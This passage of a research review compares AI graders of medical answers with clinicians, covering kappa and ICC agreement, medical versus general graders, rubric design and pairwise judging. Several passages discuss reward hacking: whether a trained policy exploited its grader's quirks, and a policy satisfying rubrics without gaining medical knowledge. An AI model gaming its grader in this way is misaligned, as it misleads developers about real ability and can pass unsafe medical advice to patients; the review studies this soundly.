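The most direct test of a grader used to train a medical model changes all three. In *HuatuoGPT-3*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) needed to grade thousands of open-ended medical answers without paying for GPT-4.1 throughout training. They had GPT-4.1 label a sample of answers and trained an 8-billion-parameter grader on those labels. A doctor then judged 200 items, each pairing one answer with one criterion. The small grader agreed with the doctor less than GPT-4.1 did, with a kappa of 0.62 versus 0.72 and an F1 score of 0.81 versus 0.85.

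The general model agreed with the doctor slightly more often. If about half the criteria were met, those kappas correspond to raw agreement of 81% and 86%, a difference of ten verdicts in 200. With so few items, each kappa is uncertain by roughly 0.1 in either direction. The comparison also used only one doctor. Physicians in the Japanese HealthBench study reached a kappa of just 0.51 with one another, so a second doctor might have changed either figure.

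The small grader was also unlikely to beat GPT-4.1 because it learned from GPT-4.1's labels, including the mistakes. The experiment mainly measures how much of GPT-4.1's grading a cheaper model can reproduce, which seems to be most of it.

Chen and colleagues then checked whether the policy had merely learned to please its own grader. Three graders scored the same HealthBench answers.

| Model that wrote the answers | 8B training grader | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 Chat |
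|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, the standard release | 48.5 | 45.9 | 41.8 |
| Policy trained with the 8B grader | 70.7 | 67.2 | 65.1 |
| Difference | 22.2 | 21.3 | 23.3 |

The small grader is the most lenient of the three. If the policy had exploited that grader's quirks, the policy's lead should shrink under another grader, but it grows slightly under GPT-5 Chat. This is only partial evidence against exploitation, because an error common to all three graders would raise every column. They applied the same rubrics, and two are OpenAI models while the third learned from one. The table also doesn't compare the policy before and after training. The policy started from the raw base version of Qwen3-8B and learned from answers by the larger model DeepSeek-V3.2 as well as from the grades.

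*MedPsy* (2026), which describes a family of small medical models, reports a similar result with different graders. CompassJudger-2-32B, a model built for judging, gave the highest HealthBench scores, followed by Llama-3.3-70B and then GPT-OSS-120B. The released models ranked in the same order under all three graders. The comparison has no doctors' labels, so it doesn't show whether CompassJudger-2-32B was too generous or the other two were too harsh.

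How the grades affected the policy is a separate question from how well they matched the doctor's. Chen and colleagues trained one policy on 10,000 exam questions with known answers, another on 10,000 open-ended tasks with rubrics, and a third on both sets. Medbullets and MedXpertQA in the table are multiple-choice medical tests.

| Source of reward | HealthBench | HealthBench Hard | Medbullets | MedXpertQA |
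|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, before training | 22.1 | 0.0 | 30.7 | 11.7 |
| Exam answers only | 24.2 | 3.2 | 64.5 | 24.8 |
| Rubric grades only | 63.7 | 36.6 | 44.8 | 12.5 |
| Both | 65.4 | 39.1 | 64.0 | 24.9 |

Training on the grader's rewards almost tripled the HealthBench score but barely changed the score on MedXpertQA, the harder of the two exams. A policy can evidently learn to satisfy a rubric without learning much of the medicine that an expert-level exam tests. Chen and colleagues conclude that the two rewards complement each other, since the mixed run also has the best HealthBench score. But that run had twice as many training examples, which could account for a gain of 1.7 points.

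In this system, the grader's scores also determined when the policy stopped learning from a stronger model, the teacher. Each question came with one answer from the teacher, which joined the training group only if it scored higher than all eight of the policy's own attempts. This let the policy imitate the teacher early in training and rely on its own attempts later. But a single overrated attempt was enough to exclude a better answer from the teacher, so a lenient grader could end the teaching too soon.

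Whether this happened is unknown, because Chen and colleagues report no run in which GPT-4.1 supplied the training rewards. That run would have shown how the lower kappa affected the policy. The effect can't have been ruinous, because the largest model from the same recipe, with 27 billion parameters, scored 71.4 on HealthBench Professional, a set of tasks written by physicians, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.5.

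### What medical knowledge adds

Ajmal M., Roy and colleagues (2026) found in *CLExEval* that models with more medical training were worse at spotting medical errors. They took 40 cases of rare disease and made several versions of each, removing more of the diagnostic clues each time. Models worked through the cases and physicians scored the results. The team then asked four models to grade 142 answers that the physicians had scored 0.25 or less out of 1. Each grader saw the whole case, the rubric and the correct diagnosis. Any grade of 0.75 or more counted as a false pass.

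| Grader | Medical model? | False passes | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| HuatuoGPT-o1-8B | Yes | 138 of 138 | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | No | 126 of 142 | 88.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | No | 80 of 141 | 56.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | No | 68 of 142 | 47.9% |

The totals differ because two graders sometimes gave unusable output. The first three models are the same size, so size cannot explain why the medical model did worst. If it had been used as the grader in training, it would have given the policy little or no signal on these answers.

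Two problems limit what the ranking shows. First, the set contained only failures, so it could not show how often a grader rejects correct answers. A grader that rejected everything would have ranked first, and GPT-4o-mini may have led partly because it is generally severe. Second, HuatuoGPT-o1 had written some of the answers, and Ajmal M. and colleagues found that it favoured its own work. Even allowing for both problems, a grader that approved every failure despite being given the correct diagnosis performed badly.

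Medical models have done little better at choosing between answers. *Med-RewardBench* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured how often 32 models made the same choices as three general practitioners, who compared pairs of answers to 1,026 questions about medical images. The doctors picked the better answer on six qualities, including accuracy and relevance. Guessing would match their choices about 50% of the time.

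| Model | Type | Agreement with the doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Med-Flamingo (9B) | Medical | 51.3% |
| LLaVA-Med (7B) | Medical | 54.8% |
| STLLaVA-Med (7B) | Medical | 55.2% |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision (7B) | Medical | 55.6% |
| MedDr (40B) | Medical | 57.8% |
| InternVL2-40B | General | 59.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | General | 65.0% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | General | 65.3% |
| OpenAI o1 | General | 68.9% |

With about a thousand cases, a gap of two or three points could be chance, so MedDr and the general model of the same size are effectively tied. The gap between the small medical models and Qwen2.5-VL-7B is too large to be chance. But Qwen2.5-VL-7B is newer, and a medical model based on it might have done just as well. Some general models also did badly. Ding and colleagues report an overall score of 52.1% for GPT-4o, but its scores for the 13 parts of the body average about 56%, so the overall figure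 may be a mistake.

All these medical models learned to answer medical questions, not to grade answers. Their extra training may also have added less medical knowledge than the label "medical" suggests. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (Keng and Sun, 2026) compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with UltraMedical, a version of the same model further trained on medical data. In the first test, each model read a passage from a patient's record and chose the correct definition of a medical term from five options. The general model got 76.1% right and the medical one 74.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. In the second, the models judged whether a word in the record was jargon that a layperson would probably not understand. The general model scored 58.8% and the medical one 53.1%, where guessing would score 50%.

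In the second test, only the medical model was wrong on 368 items, and in 367 of these it had labelled an ordinary term as jargon. It was also overconfident. Keng and Sun traced the problem to a few internal components that pushed towards the answer "jargon", and reducing the influence of these components closed the gap with the general model. This suggests that medical training had biased the model towards answering "jargon" without removing its knowledge. A yes-or-no grader with such a bias would make many errors of one kind, much as HuatuoGPT-o1 did. However, the two studies used different models, and Keng and Sun tested vocabulary rather than grading.

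One result is more favourable to medical models. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) cites an experiment in which five open models graded the safety of answers to 270 medical questions. OpenBioLLM-70B, a medical model, agreed with human annotators 89% of the time on whether an answer left out important content. This figure is not corrected for chance agreement, so it may be inflated if omissions were rare.

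### What practice in grading adds

Practice at grading has a better record than medical knowledge, at least for weak models. Croxford, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare*, tested graders on summaries of hospital records, which help doctors prepare to see patients with several earlier visits. Seven physicians had scored 200 summaries for accuracy, thoroughness, organization and six other qualities. The team used 160 for development and 40 for the test. They compared the physicians' median for each score with the median of seven runs of the grader. The table gives the ICC for some of the graders.

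| Grader | Method | ICC |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3-mini | Prompt with five scored examples | 0.818 |
| OpenAI o3-mini | Prompt only | 0.803 |
| OpenAI o3-mini | Several copies discuss the scores | 0.768 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (761B) | Prompt only | 0.762 |
| Mixtral 8×22B | Trained on physicians' scores | 0.746 |
| Mixtral 8×22B | Prompt only | 0.733 |
| GPT-4o | Prompt only | 0.730 |
| DeepSeek-distilled Qwen (32B) | Prompt only | 0.721 |
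| Llama 3.1 8B | Trained on physicians' scores | 0.560 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Prompt only | 0.332 |

In the first of two training stages, the model learned to reproduce individual physicians' scores, which barely improved Llama's result, to 0.356. The second stage used direct preference optimization (DPO), which shows a model pairs of outputs and makes the preferred one more likely. The preferred output contained the physicians' median scores, and the rejected one contained the same scores raised by a point, to discourage generous grading. Llama then reached 0.560, a large improvement but still well below every larger model in the table.

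The two training stages together raised Mixtral's ICC by just 0.013, although a single run took 24 hours on two high-end GPUs for the first stage and 60 hours for the second. Mixtral's typical score also remained a point above the physicians', a difference that the consistency version of the ICC does not count. The best prompted grader needed no training and cost about 5 cents per summary.

Some of what Mixtral learned may have carried over to another task. The team tested the trained model, without further training, on lists of diagnoses drawn from a different hospital's records. It reached an ICC of 0.666, compared with 0.596 for the original model. This is only weak evidence that grading skill transfers, because the test had just 31 summaries and the margins of error overlap.

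Discussion between several copies of o3-mini made the grading worse. In one example, physicians gave a summary a median score of 3 out of 5 for organization, and a single copy of o3-mini also gave it a 3. In the group version, one copy was told to score high and another to score low, but both gave the summary a 5, and the copy in charge treated their agreement as decisive.

Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, provide the clearest evidence that training on scored examples improves a grader, because they compare the same model before and after that training. They started with Qwen3-32B, a general model, and used physicians' scores to train a small set of added weights for each scoring rubric. The resulting grader, PrecepTron, was trained on between 2 and 46 cases per task. Its agreement with physicians rose on all five tasks, by 4 to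 15 percentage points. Model size was constant and there was no separate training on medical text, so the gain must come from the scored examples.

The largest gain came on a 19-point rubric for diagnostic reasoning. A grade counted as agreeing if it fell within 10% of the physicians' score. After training on 93 answers to two cases, the model's agreement rose from 46% to 61%. With only the published rubric as guidance, GPT-5 reached 30%, Claude Opus 4.6 28% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 68%.

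Adding five scored examples to the prompt instead of training Qwen3-32B lowered its agreement on consultation notes from 76% to 67%. Most answers in the training data had high scores, so Buckley and colleagues repeated the rarer low-scoring ones during training. Without this step, kappa on the consultation notes dropped from 0.72 to 0.51 while agreement stayed about the same, because the grader gave the most common scores more often.

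PrecepTron was trained on a few dozen scored examples, while GPT-5 and the other large models had none, so the comparison doesn't show that a little training makes a small model the better medical grader. Nobody knows how the large models would have done with the same training. PrecepTron also learned the scoring habits of the physicians who later served as the standard. On the diagnostic rubric, those physicians gave 74% of the points on average and GPT-5 gave 59%. A grader that is 15 points stricter will usually fall outside a 10% tolerance, even if it ranks the answers perfectly.

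Part of PrecepTron's advantage could disappear in a training loop, because GRPO cancels any constant difference in strictness. Some of it may well remain, since the examples could also have taught the model which answers the physicians preferred. Buckley and colleagues did not train a policy, so their results don't show how much would remain.

Ding and colleagues also trained Qwen2-VL-7B on 10,000 examples based on a larger general model's output instead of doctors' judgments. Its agreement with the doctors rose from 52.2% to 57.5%, while a version trained with DPO reached 54.9%. For the searching grader, too, access to medical sources added only about a point once the grader had learned from labelled verdicts.

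### How much is size

A grader's size matters a great deal among the smallest models and much less among larger ones. Croxford and colleagues found that a 32-billion-parameter model scored within 0.041 of DeepSeek-R1, which is more than twenty times larger. An 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 had an ICC of only 0.183. Training on physicians' scores helped the 8-billion-parameter Llama but did not make up for its small size.

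Among larger models, other differences matter more than specialization. The o3-mini grader beat GPT-4o by 0.073 with the same kind of prompt, which Croxford and colleagues attribute to its ability to reason before answering. The lead was widest on qualities such as synthesis, or how well a summary draws information together. In one case GPT-4o gave a summary's synthesis a favorable comment and a score of 5, while o3-mini gave it 2, the same as the physicians' median, because the statements were only loosely grouped. A model's age also matters. In the image comparisons, Qwen2.5-VL-7B matched a model from the previous generation with ten times as many parameters.

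These results make it hard to blame the 8B grader's loss to GPT-4.1 on any one cause. Its size probably contributed, and its teacher limited what it could learn. A cleaner experiment would compare four copies of one model: one unchanged, one trained on medical text, one trained on physicians' grades, and one trained on both. All four would grade the same answers, and each would then be used to train a policy for an independent panel to assess. For now, the evidence favours a capable general model with some training on physicians' grades over a model whose only specialization is training on medical text.

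### No equivalent test in finance

No published study appears to have given a finance-tuned grader and a general one the same answers and compared their grades with analysts' judgments. Existing checks involve one kind of grader at a time. *Beyond Knowledge to Agency* (2025) compares four general-model graders, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, with three financial professionals. *AgenticFinBench* (2026) validates its own evaluator against senior financial experts. In *Fin-PRM*, the finance-trained grader beat graders trained for mathematics, but the team measured success mainly with exam answers.

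Finance researchers may have had less need for such a test, because the systems in Pan and colleagues' survey work largely on tasks with a definite output. Trading-R1, for example, chooses one of five actions from "strong sell" to "strong buy". Fin-o1's rule-based reward combines accuracy, format and logical consistency, with a bonus for correct answers longer than 8,192 tokens. None of this helps to grade an investment memo or an answer to a client's question about a pension, where the grader has to replace an analyst's opinion.

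A suitable design for testing this already exists in law. *LegalRewardBench* (2026) compares three kinds of grader on choosing between pairs of legal answers: general models with a prompt, models trained to write judgments, and models trained to produce a score. The generative graders judge each pair twice, once in each order, so that a preference for the first answer doesn't distort the result. A financial version would need analysts to compare a few hundred pairs of answers, a modest cost compared with training a specialized model.

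In the meantime, developers can improve a general grader's instructions. In *FrontierFinance* (2026), which tests AI agents on financial modelling, a detailed rubric raised the correlation between a general grader's scores and human experts' scores from 0.20 to 0.62, but its scores were still too high. For a financial developer with limited access to analysts, having them write rubrics and score a few dozen answers seems more sensible than paying for a model trained on financial text, although the evidence for using scored answers comes only from medicine.

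## How closely graders agree with clinicians

A grader's agreement with clinicians is usually compared with how well clinicians agree with one another. Both kinds of agreement depend heavily on the task, and in some of the best-known studies, agreement among clinicians is low.

### Open health conversations

OpenAI's validation of its HealthBench grader is the largest comparison of this kind. In it, 186 physicians gave 60,896 verdicts on 29,511 cases, each consisting of one answer judged against one criterion. Most cases have verdicts from two physicians. GPT-4.1 graded the same cases and reached a macro F1 of 0.709. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that the physicians' macro F1 with one another ranged from 0.57 to 0.73, depending on the theme of the conversation.

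GPT-4.1 agreed with the physicians about as well as they agreed with each other, but that is a low standard. The physicians split on 22.5% of cases and marked 77% of criteria as met. Two raters who marked 77% as met at random would agree on 0.77² + 0.23² = 64.6% of cases. The physicians' actual agreement of 77.5% therefore gives a kappa of only about 0.36, compared with 0.51 for the physicians in the Japanese version of the benchmark.

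Borgohain and Mariathas looked for the sources of disagreement among physicians. Differences in how leniently physicians grade overall accounted for just 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. Removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points, and medical specialty also made little difference. The choice of criterion accounted for 15.8% of the variation in verdicts, but for no more than 7% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed.

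That leaves 81.8% of the variation in verdicts, which Borgohain and Mariathas attribute to noise in how physicians judge particular cases. This estimate of noise seems too high because their statistical model has no term for the answer itself, and some answers do meet a criterion while others don't. A kappa of 0.36 implies that two physicians share roughly 36% of the variation, and the criterion explains only 16 percentage points of that. The other 20 points or so are probably real differences between answers. That would still leave about 60% of the variation as disagreement.

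Missing information explains a small part of the disagreement. In a separate exercise, physicians had labelled some of the conversations by the kind of uncertainty they contained. Disagreement was 28.0% where a conversation lacked context or had ambiguous wording, but 13.4% where the medicine itself was uncertain and 13.2% where there was no uncertainty. So doctors seem to agree fairly well that a question has no settled answer, and to disagree more when they have to guess what the patient meant. Filling such gaps would raise agreement, but patients often leave things out, so a set of clearer, more complete questions might test a different skill.

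These labels explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Attempts to predict disagreement from the text did little better than chance, so a developer can't easily identify the contested cases in advance and pay for more opinions on those alone. Some of the remaining variation may arise because the same physician would judge a case differently on another occasion. No physician in HealthBench judged the same case twice, but Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study of breast biopsies in which pathologists who re-examined borderline slides repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time.

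### Clinical notes and patient questions

*MedHELM* (Bedi, Cui and colleagues, 2025) introduced a collection of benchmarks that covers clinical decisions, notes, patient communication, research and administration. For tasks with free-text answers, three language models score each answer for accuracy, completeness and clarity, and the benchmark combines their scores. Researchers often call such a group of graders a jury.

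The journal version, *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (2026), compares the jury with 20 practising clinicians on 56 answers (31 clinical notes and 25 replies to patients' questions). The jury's ICC with the clinicians was 0.47, and the clinicians' average ICC with one another was 0.43. With so few answers, the difference of 0.04 could easily be due to chance.

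The comparison also included two older automatic measures that score a text by its similarity to a reference text. ROUGE-L measures shared sequences of words and had an ICC of 0.36. BERTScore uses a small language model to measure how similar the words are in meaning and had an ICC of 0.44. Neither measure assesses medical accuracy, but BERTScore agreed with the clinicians about as well as they agreed with each other.

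Agreement can be much higher on notes alone. Croxford and colleagues' best grader reached an ICC of 0.818. But they compared it with the median of several physicians' scores, which is more stable than one clinician's opinion, so the two results are not directly comparable.

### Narrow tasks

Collaco, Wood and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, report some of the highest agreement in medicine. They studied 1,285 real exchanges between 112 patients and a Mayo Clinic assistant that answers patients' questions before and after surgery. Two physicians from a group of three classified each exchange independently and then settled any differences, with the third's help if necessary.

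The classification had four categories. Replies to questions within the assistant's remit were either adequate or inadequate. For questions outside it, such as those about insurance, the assistant had either rightly declined or wrongly engaged. The grader made the same decisions in the same order, and its prompt included approved clinical guidance and worked examples. The team refined that prompt on 132 simulated questions and did not change it for the real ones.

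The grader chose the same category as the physicians in 93.1% of exchanges, with a kappa of 0.852. The table reduces the four categories to two.

| | Physicians: acceptable | Physicians: unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Grader: acceptable | 878 | 35 |
| Grader: unacceptable | 50 | 322 |

The false-pass rate was 9.8% (35 of 357), and the false-fail rate was 5.4% (50 of 928). Collaco and colleagues examined the 50 false fails and found that the grader was mostly stricter than the doctors. In half of them, it marked the reply as incomplete or as not answering the precise question. They did not publish a similar review of the 35 false passes, which matter more to patients, so it is unclear whether those replies were slightly vague or dangerous. Gemini 2.5 Flash powered both the assistant and the grader, so a gap in its knowledge could have caused a bad reply and also led the grader to pass it.

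The kappa of 0.852 is high partly because of how the test was designed. The physicians and the grader followed the same decision tree. The grader was also compared with a consensus the physicians reached by discussion, which should contain fewer slips than one person's verdict. The main text doesn't compare this kappa with the physicians' agreement before the discussion.

Bulla, Lavinsky and colleagues (2026) compared model graders with clinicians in *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment*. They took 400 questions about eye conditions from YouTube comments and had four language models answer them. Two other models graded each answer, and a third broke ties. A senior ophthalmologist and an ophthalmology resident independently rated 640 of the answers for three qualities. The table shows the kappa for each pair of raters.

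| Quality | Scale | Grader and ophthalmologist | Grader and resident | Ophthalmologist and resident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Yes or no | 0.788 | 0.745 | 0.664 |
| Empathy | Three levels | 0.791 | 0.736 | 0.650 |
| Completeness | Three levels | 0.436 | 0.471 | 0.572 |

For accuracy and empathy, the grader agreed with each doctor more than the doctors agreed with each other. The ophthalmologist wrote the reference answers that the grader used to judge accuracy, which gave the grader an advantage in matching that doctor. But this doesn't easily explain why the grader also agreed with the resident more than the ophthalmologist did.

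The order reverses for completeness, which required the grader to identify every medical question in a patient's message and check whether the answer dealt with each one. A long message may contain a question that isn't phrased as one, such as a remark that the drops sting. The two doctors apparently agreed with each other more than with the grader about what the patient wanted to know.

The accuracy figures would probably be worse on ordinary answers. Bulla and colleagues chose the 640 answers so that the grader had marked about half of them inaccurate, compared with only about 5% of all 6,400. Suppose the ophthalmologist would disagree with about 10% of the grader's verdicts of either kind. Over the full set, raw agreement would still be about 90%, but kappa would drop to about 0.4, because the ophthalmologist would find many errors among the answers the grader had passed. The real figure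 depends on how often the grader passes answers the ophthalmologist would mark inaccurate, which the study doesn't report.

*MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* tests graders on an even narrower task, deciding whether a given fact appears in a clinical summary. It compares their answers with the majority vote of seven physicians. A jury of ten models had a kappa of 0.81 with that majority, compared with 0.67 for a single physician. The jury's lead was 0.15, with an uncertainty range of −0.01 to 0.29. On summaries from a second system, the lead shrank to 0.02. The jury was therefore not meaningfully worse than one physician at this task, and it may have been better.

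### Who writes the rubric

In these studies, the clinicians and the grader judged the same answers. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*, Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026) instead examined whether a language model can write the rubric as well as a clinician can. The work came from Canvas Medical, which makes medical record software, and tested the company's own tool for turning recorded consultations into notes.

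Twenty clinicians wrote rubrics for 823 cases, with two clinicians per case. Each clinician first picked the best and worst of several notes. A rubric counted as valid only if a grader using it scored the best note above the worst in every combination of three repeated runs. Only 3,060 of 5,797 rubrics passed, which suggests that clinical preferences are hard to turn into criteria that a model will apply as intended. OpenAI's o3 wrote a third rubric for each case, but these rubrics did not go through this test.

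The same grader then scored ten notes per case with each rubric, and the team compared the resulting rankings using Kendall's tau:

tau = (pairs of notes in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

Ten notes make 45 pairs. If two rubrics put 32 of them in the same order and 13 in the opposite order, tau is (32 − 13)/45 = 0.42. This resembles how GRPO compares answers within a group.

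For the first four versions of the tool, the median tau between two clinicians' rubrics was between 0.47 and 0.57, and the tau between a clinician's rubric and o3's was between 0.34 and 0.44. For the last three versions, the tau between clinicians fell to between 0.38 and 0.43, while the tau between a clinician and o3 rose to between 0.42 and 0.46. By this measure, o3's rubrics now agreed with a clinician's at least as well as a second clinician's did.

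But most of the change came from the clinicians. Averaged over the versions in each group, their tau dropped by about 0.12, while o3's rose by about 0.06. By then the tool had improved so much that the median note scored about 95%, and ranking ten nearly perfect notes depends on small differences. Shah and colleagues attribute the rest of the change to better rubrics from the model. This is hard to accept, because the team seems to have used the same o3-written rubric for each case across every version.

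Shah and colleagues warn that similar rankings don't make two rubrics clinically equivalent, since each may reward different things. A clinician's rubric, however, took about 18 minutes and cost $29.50, while one from o3 cost about 2 cents. Training needs thousands of rubrics, so it may be sensible to have clinicians write enough of them to check those written by a model.

### Scoring one text or choosing between two

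In *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*, Pakull, Warmer and colleagues (2026) tested how well six open models could score one text, choose the better of two, and look for a particular fault. They used German documents from one university hospital and measured agreement with Gwet's coefficient, which resembles kappa but stays high when one verdict is rare. The values in the table are therefore not comparable with the kappas above.

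| Task | Experts and texts | Experts with each other | Graders with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score summaries of medical reports | 3 or 4 clinicians, 105 summaries | 0.96 | 0.62 to 0.87 |
| Score summaries of nursing records | At least 4 raters, 97 summaries | 0.80 | 0.69 to 0.86 |
| Find errors in letters to cancer patients | 2 oncologists, 710 passages | 0.89 | 0.52 to 0.88 |
| Choose between two discharge summaries | 4 clinicians, 35 pairs | 0.78 | 0.20 to 0.50 |

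The graders did by far the worst when choosing between two texts. Each pair contained one summary by a doctor and one by a language model. The clinicians preferred the doctor's text 84.6% of the time, while one of the better graders did so only 66.3% of the time. The graders also reversed between 17% and 34% of their choices when the two texts swapped places. The audit used 35 pairs and different documents for every task, so it can't separate the effect of the format from the effect of the material. The results are still a warning for developers who train reward models on a grader's pairwise preferences.

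The scoring results look much better, but the coefficient gives generous credit for near misses. On a five-point scale, a score one point off counts as 94% agreement. The grader that Pakull and colleagues selected for scoring gave a different rating from the clinicians in 57.2% of cases. It overrated the brevity of the report summaries by 1.3 points on average. A constant error like this is harmless in GRPO but would make a quality check with a fixed pass mark unreliable.

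When graders searched for errors, the median agreement coefficient was about 0.84, but they caught anywhere from 13% to 90% of the major and critical errors. Most passages contained no such error, so a grader could miss nearly all of them and still agree with the oncologists most of the time. MedGemma, the only medical model in the group, caught the smallest share. The setup that caught 90% had the lowest coefficient, 0.52, because it also raised many false alarms.

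More detailed instructions did not reliably help. Giving the graders the written rules used to train the human raters moved every model's scores further from the experts'. Adding examples of scored texts improved scoring for most models but lowered the share of errors that one of them caught by 15 percentage points. No prompt improved any model's results on all three tasks, so developers have to test a prompt on the task it is intended for.

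### Why diagnostic reasoning is harder to grade

Comparing a diagnosis with a known answer is fairly easy. In *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents*, a grader that did this agreed with a physician on 96.5% of 200 cases. Most of the disagreements were about how specific a diagnosis had to be, such as whether "possible lung infection or tumor progression" should count as pneumonia.

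In *Can LLMs Accurately Score Medical Diagnoses and Clinical Reasoning?*, Rouillard, Mundia and colleagues (2026) used 300 real cases from South African public hospitals. Panels of two specialists made their own diagnosis for each case, then scored 330 diagnoses by ward doctors and language models. They rated the main diagnosis, the list of alternatives, the reasoning and the risk to the patient on five-point scales. A jury of three models scored the same diagnoses using the panel's conclusions as a reference, and other specialist panels rescored 30 of them in the same way.

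The jury models gave the same score as the first panel only 20% to 32% of the time, and usually gave a lower one. The second panels, also made up of specialists and using the same reference, matched the first panel's scores only 30% to 37% of the time. The jury agreed with the first panel's ranking of the diagnoses more closely than the second panels did, though not all the differences were statistically significant.

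A grader can check whether a summary mentions a penicillin allergy by reading the summary. Scoring reasoning requires judging which alternative diagnoses deserved a mention, how much a wrong step mattered, and what treatment would have followed. If a score depends on five such judgments, and two doctors agree on each one 90% of the time, they agree on all five only 59% of the time (0.9⁵), assuming the agreements are independent.

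Reasoning also depends more on information that the grader may not have. One panel rated a stroke treatment as risky because the patient was young, but the jury had not received the patient's age. Experts also make mistakes. In another case, a panel mistakenly marked a diagnosis as dangerous for omitting tuberculosis, which was on the list.

The wider literature shows the same trend, with exceptions. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* reports 89% agreement on 13,290 factual statements in accounts of hospital stays, and 73% on the quality of mental health counselling. But the lowest figure among its 13 studies of raw agreement, 66%, comes from a highly structured task in which the grader labelled the match between two medical terms as correct, too broad, too narrow or unrelated. A fixed format evidently doesn't help much when the options are similar.

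Results can also vary within a single task. Collaco and colleagues cite a study by Williams and colleagues in which language models graded answers to questions from community health workers in Rwanda. The best grader matched human evaluators on only 4 of 11 criteria. Rouillard and colleagues add that the graders did much worse in Kinyarwanda.

### Yes-or-no criteria and rating scales

Some of the disagreement comes from the scale. *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a review of healthcare studies, reports that evaluators often interpret the same criterion differently and struggle to tell neighbouring scores apart. They also often get too little training, so they fall back on standards from their own experience.

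An answer to the warfarin question might recommend paracetamol but not mention the clinic. Two doctors may agree on both facts and still rate the answer's completeness 3 and 4 out of 5, because one cares more about monitoring. If the rubric instead has them check whether the answer recommends a safe painkiller and whether it mentions the clinic, both will say yes to the first and no to the second. The rubric's weights then determine how much the omission matters, in the same way for every answer.

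*A scalable framework for evaluating health language models* (Metwally and McDuff, 2025) describes a test of this idea at Google, using health questions about conditions such as diabetes and obesity. The team broke rating scales down into larger sets of yes-or-no questions, and agreement between raters rose significantly. The full sets took people too long, so the team used Gemini to select the yes-or-no questions relevant to each answer. Its selections matched those of three medical experts only 77% of the time, but agreement between raters stayed just as high. With these selections, evaluation took about half as long as with rating scales.

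The yes-or-no questions were also better at detecting worse answers. For 141 people with metabolic conditions, a language model answered health questions once with their full data and once without key test results. An automated grader using yes-or-no questions consistently gave the second answer a lower score, while the same grader using rating scales often did not. This was a fairly easy test, because the weaker answers lacked personal details that specific questions can check for. An answer that uses all the right data but draws a subtly wrong conclusion would be harder to catch.

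A yes-or-no format does not produce agreement by itself. HealthBench also uses yes-or-no verdicts, and its physicians still disagreed on more than a fifth of cases. Borgohain and Mariathas classified about 70% of its shared criteria as value judgments, such as whether something is appropriate, rather than questions of fact or procedure. Disagreement was slightly more common on criteria worded this way. In the ophthalmology study, agreement on empathy, rated on a three-level scale, was as good as agreement on accuracy, rated yes or no, perhaps because the three levels were clearly defined. A yes-or-no criterion seems to help most when it names something that a reader can point to in the answer.

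A rubric can raise agreement by leaving out what is hard to judge. Two doctors will readily agree on whether an answer mentions bleeding, but the patient's safety may depend on whether the warning is clear enough to act on. A rubric made entirely of simple checks could produce excellent agreement and still miss an unclear warning.

### From matching a doctor to replacing one

A grader that disagrees with a doctor no more often than a second doctor would could arguably take the second doctor's place. Suppose each doctor's scores have a correlation of 0.7 with the consensus of a large group of doctors, and the doctors' individual errors are unrelated. The scores of two doctors then have a correlation of 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. A grader with a correlation of 0.8 with the consensus would have a correlation of 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 with a single doctor. So a grader that agrees with doctors better than they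 agree with each other may well be closer to the consensus than a typical doctor is.

However, agreeing with clinicians as well as they agree with each other can be a low standard. In the MedHELM comparison, BERTScore, a measure of word similarity, had an ICC of 0.44 with clinicians, whose ICC with each other was 0.43. By this standard, BERTScore could replace a clinician, even though an answer that recommends 50 milligrams of a drug instead of 5 has almost the same wording as the correct one.

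When medical experts disagree, nearly any verdict will match one of them, so the measured agreement depends on whether a grader has to match one expert or the majority. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* describes a grader that agreed with at least one expert in 83% of cases but with the majority in only 51%.

Good agreement on average can also conceal errors that cancel out. In the Mayo Clinic study, the physicians judged 72.2% of the assistant's replies acceptable, and the grader accepted 71.1%. These figures are close because the grader's 35 false passes offset most of its 50 false fails. Such errors do no harm if the hospital only wants to know how well the assistant performs overall, but they matter to a patient who receives one of the 35 wrongly passed replies. They also matter in training, because the algorithm learns from each verdict separately.

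Agreement statistics also don't measure how much harm a mistake could do. Suppose a doctor and a grader judge the same 1,000 answers, and each makes 30 false passes and 30 false fails by the standard of an expert panel. Both get the same raw agreement, kappa and macro F1, even if 12 of the grader's false passes are dangerous and only two of the doctor's are.

Unusually, Rouillard and colleagues measured this directly, by counting how often an evaluator gave a reassuring safety score to a diagnosis that the first panel considered dangerous. The jury did so in 4.2% of dangerous cases and the second panels in 16.7%. This is the best evidence that a grader's serious mistakes can be rarer than a doctor's, but it is weak because the second panels rescored only 30 diagnoses and their figure appears to reflect at most two errors.

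The same study shows that several graders are not equivalent to several doctors, because the models often make the same errors. In eight cases at least one of the three models made a serious error, and in five of these at least two made it. The jury did no better than its best member, o3, which had an error rate of 3.2%. Two evaluators who each miss 20% of dangerous answers will both miss only 4% if their errors are independent, but may both miss nearly 20% if they have the same blind spots. Doctors can have common blind spots too, but a single grader used for a whole training run applies the same blind spots thousands of times.

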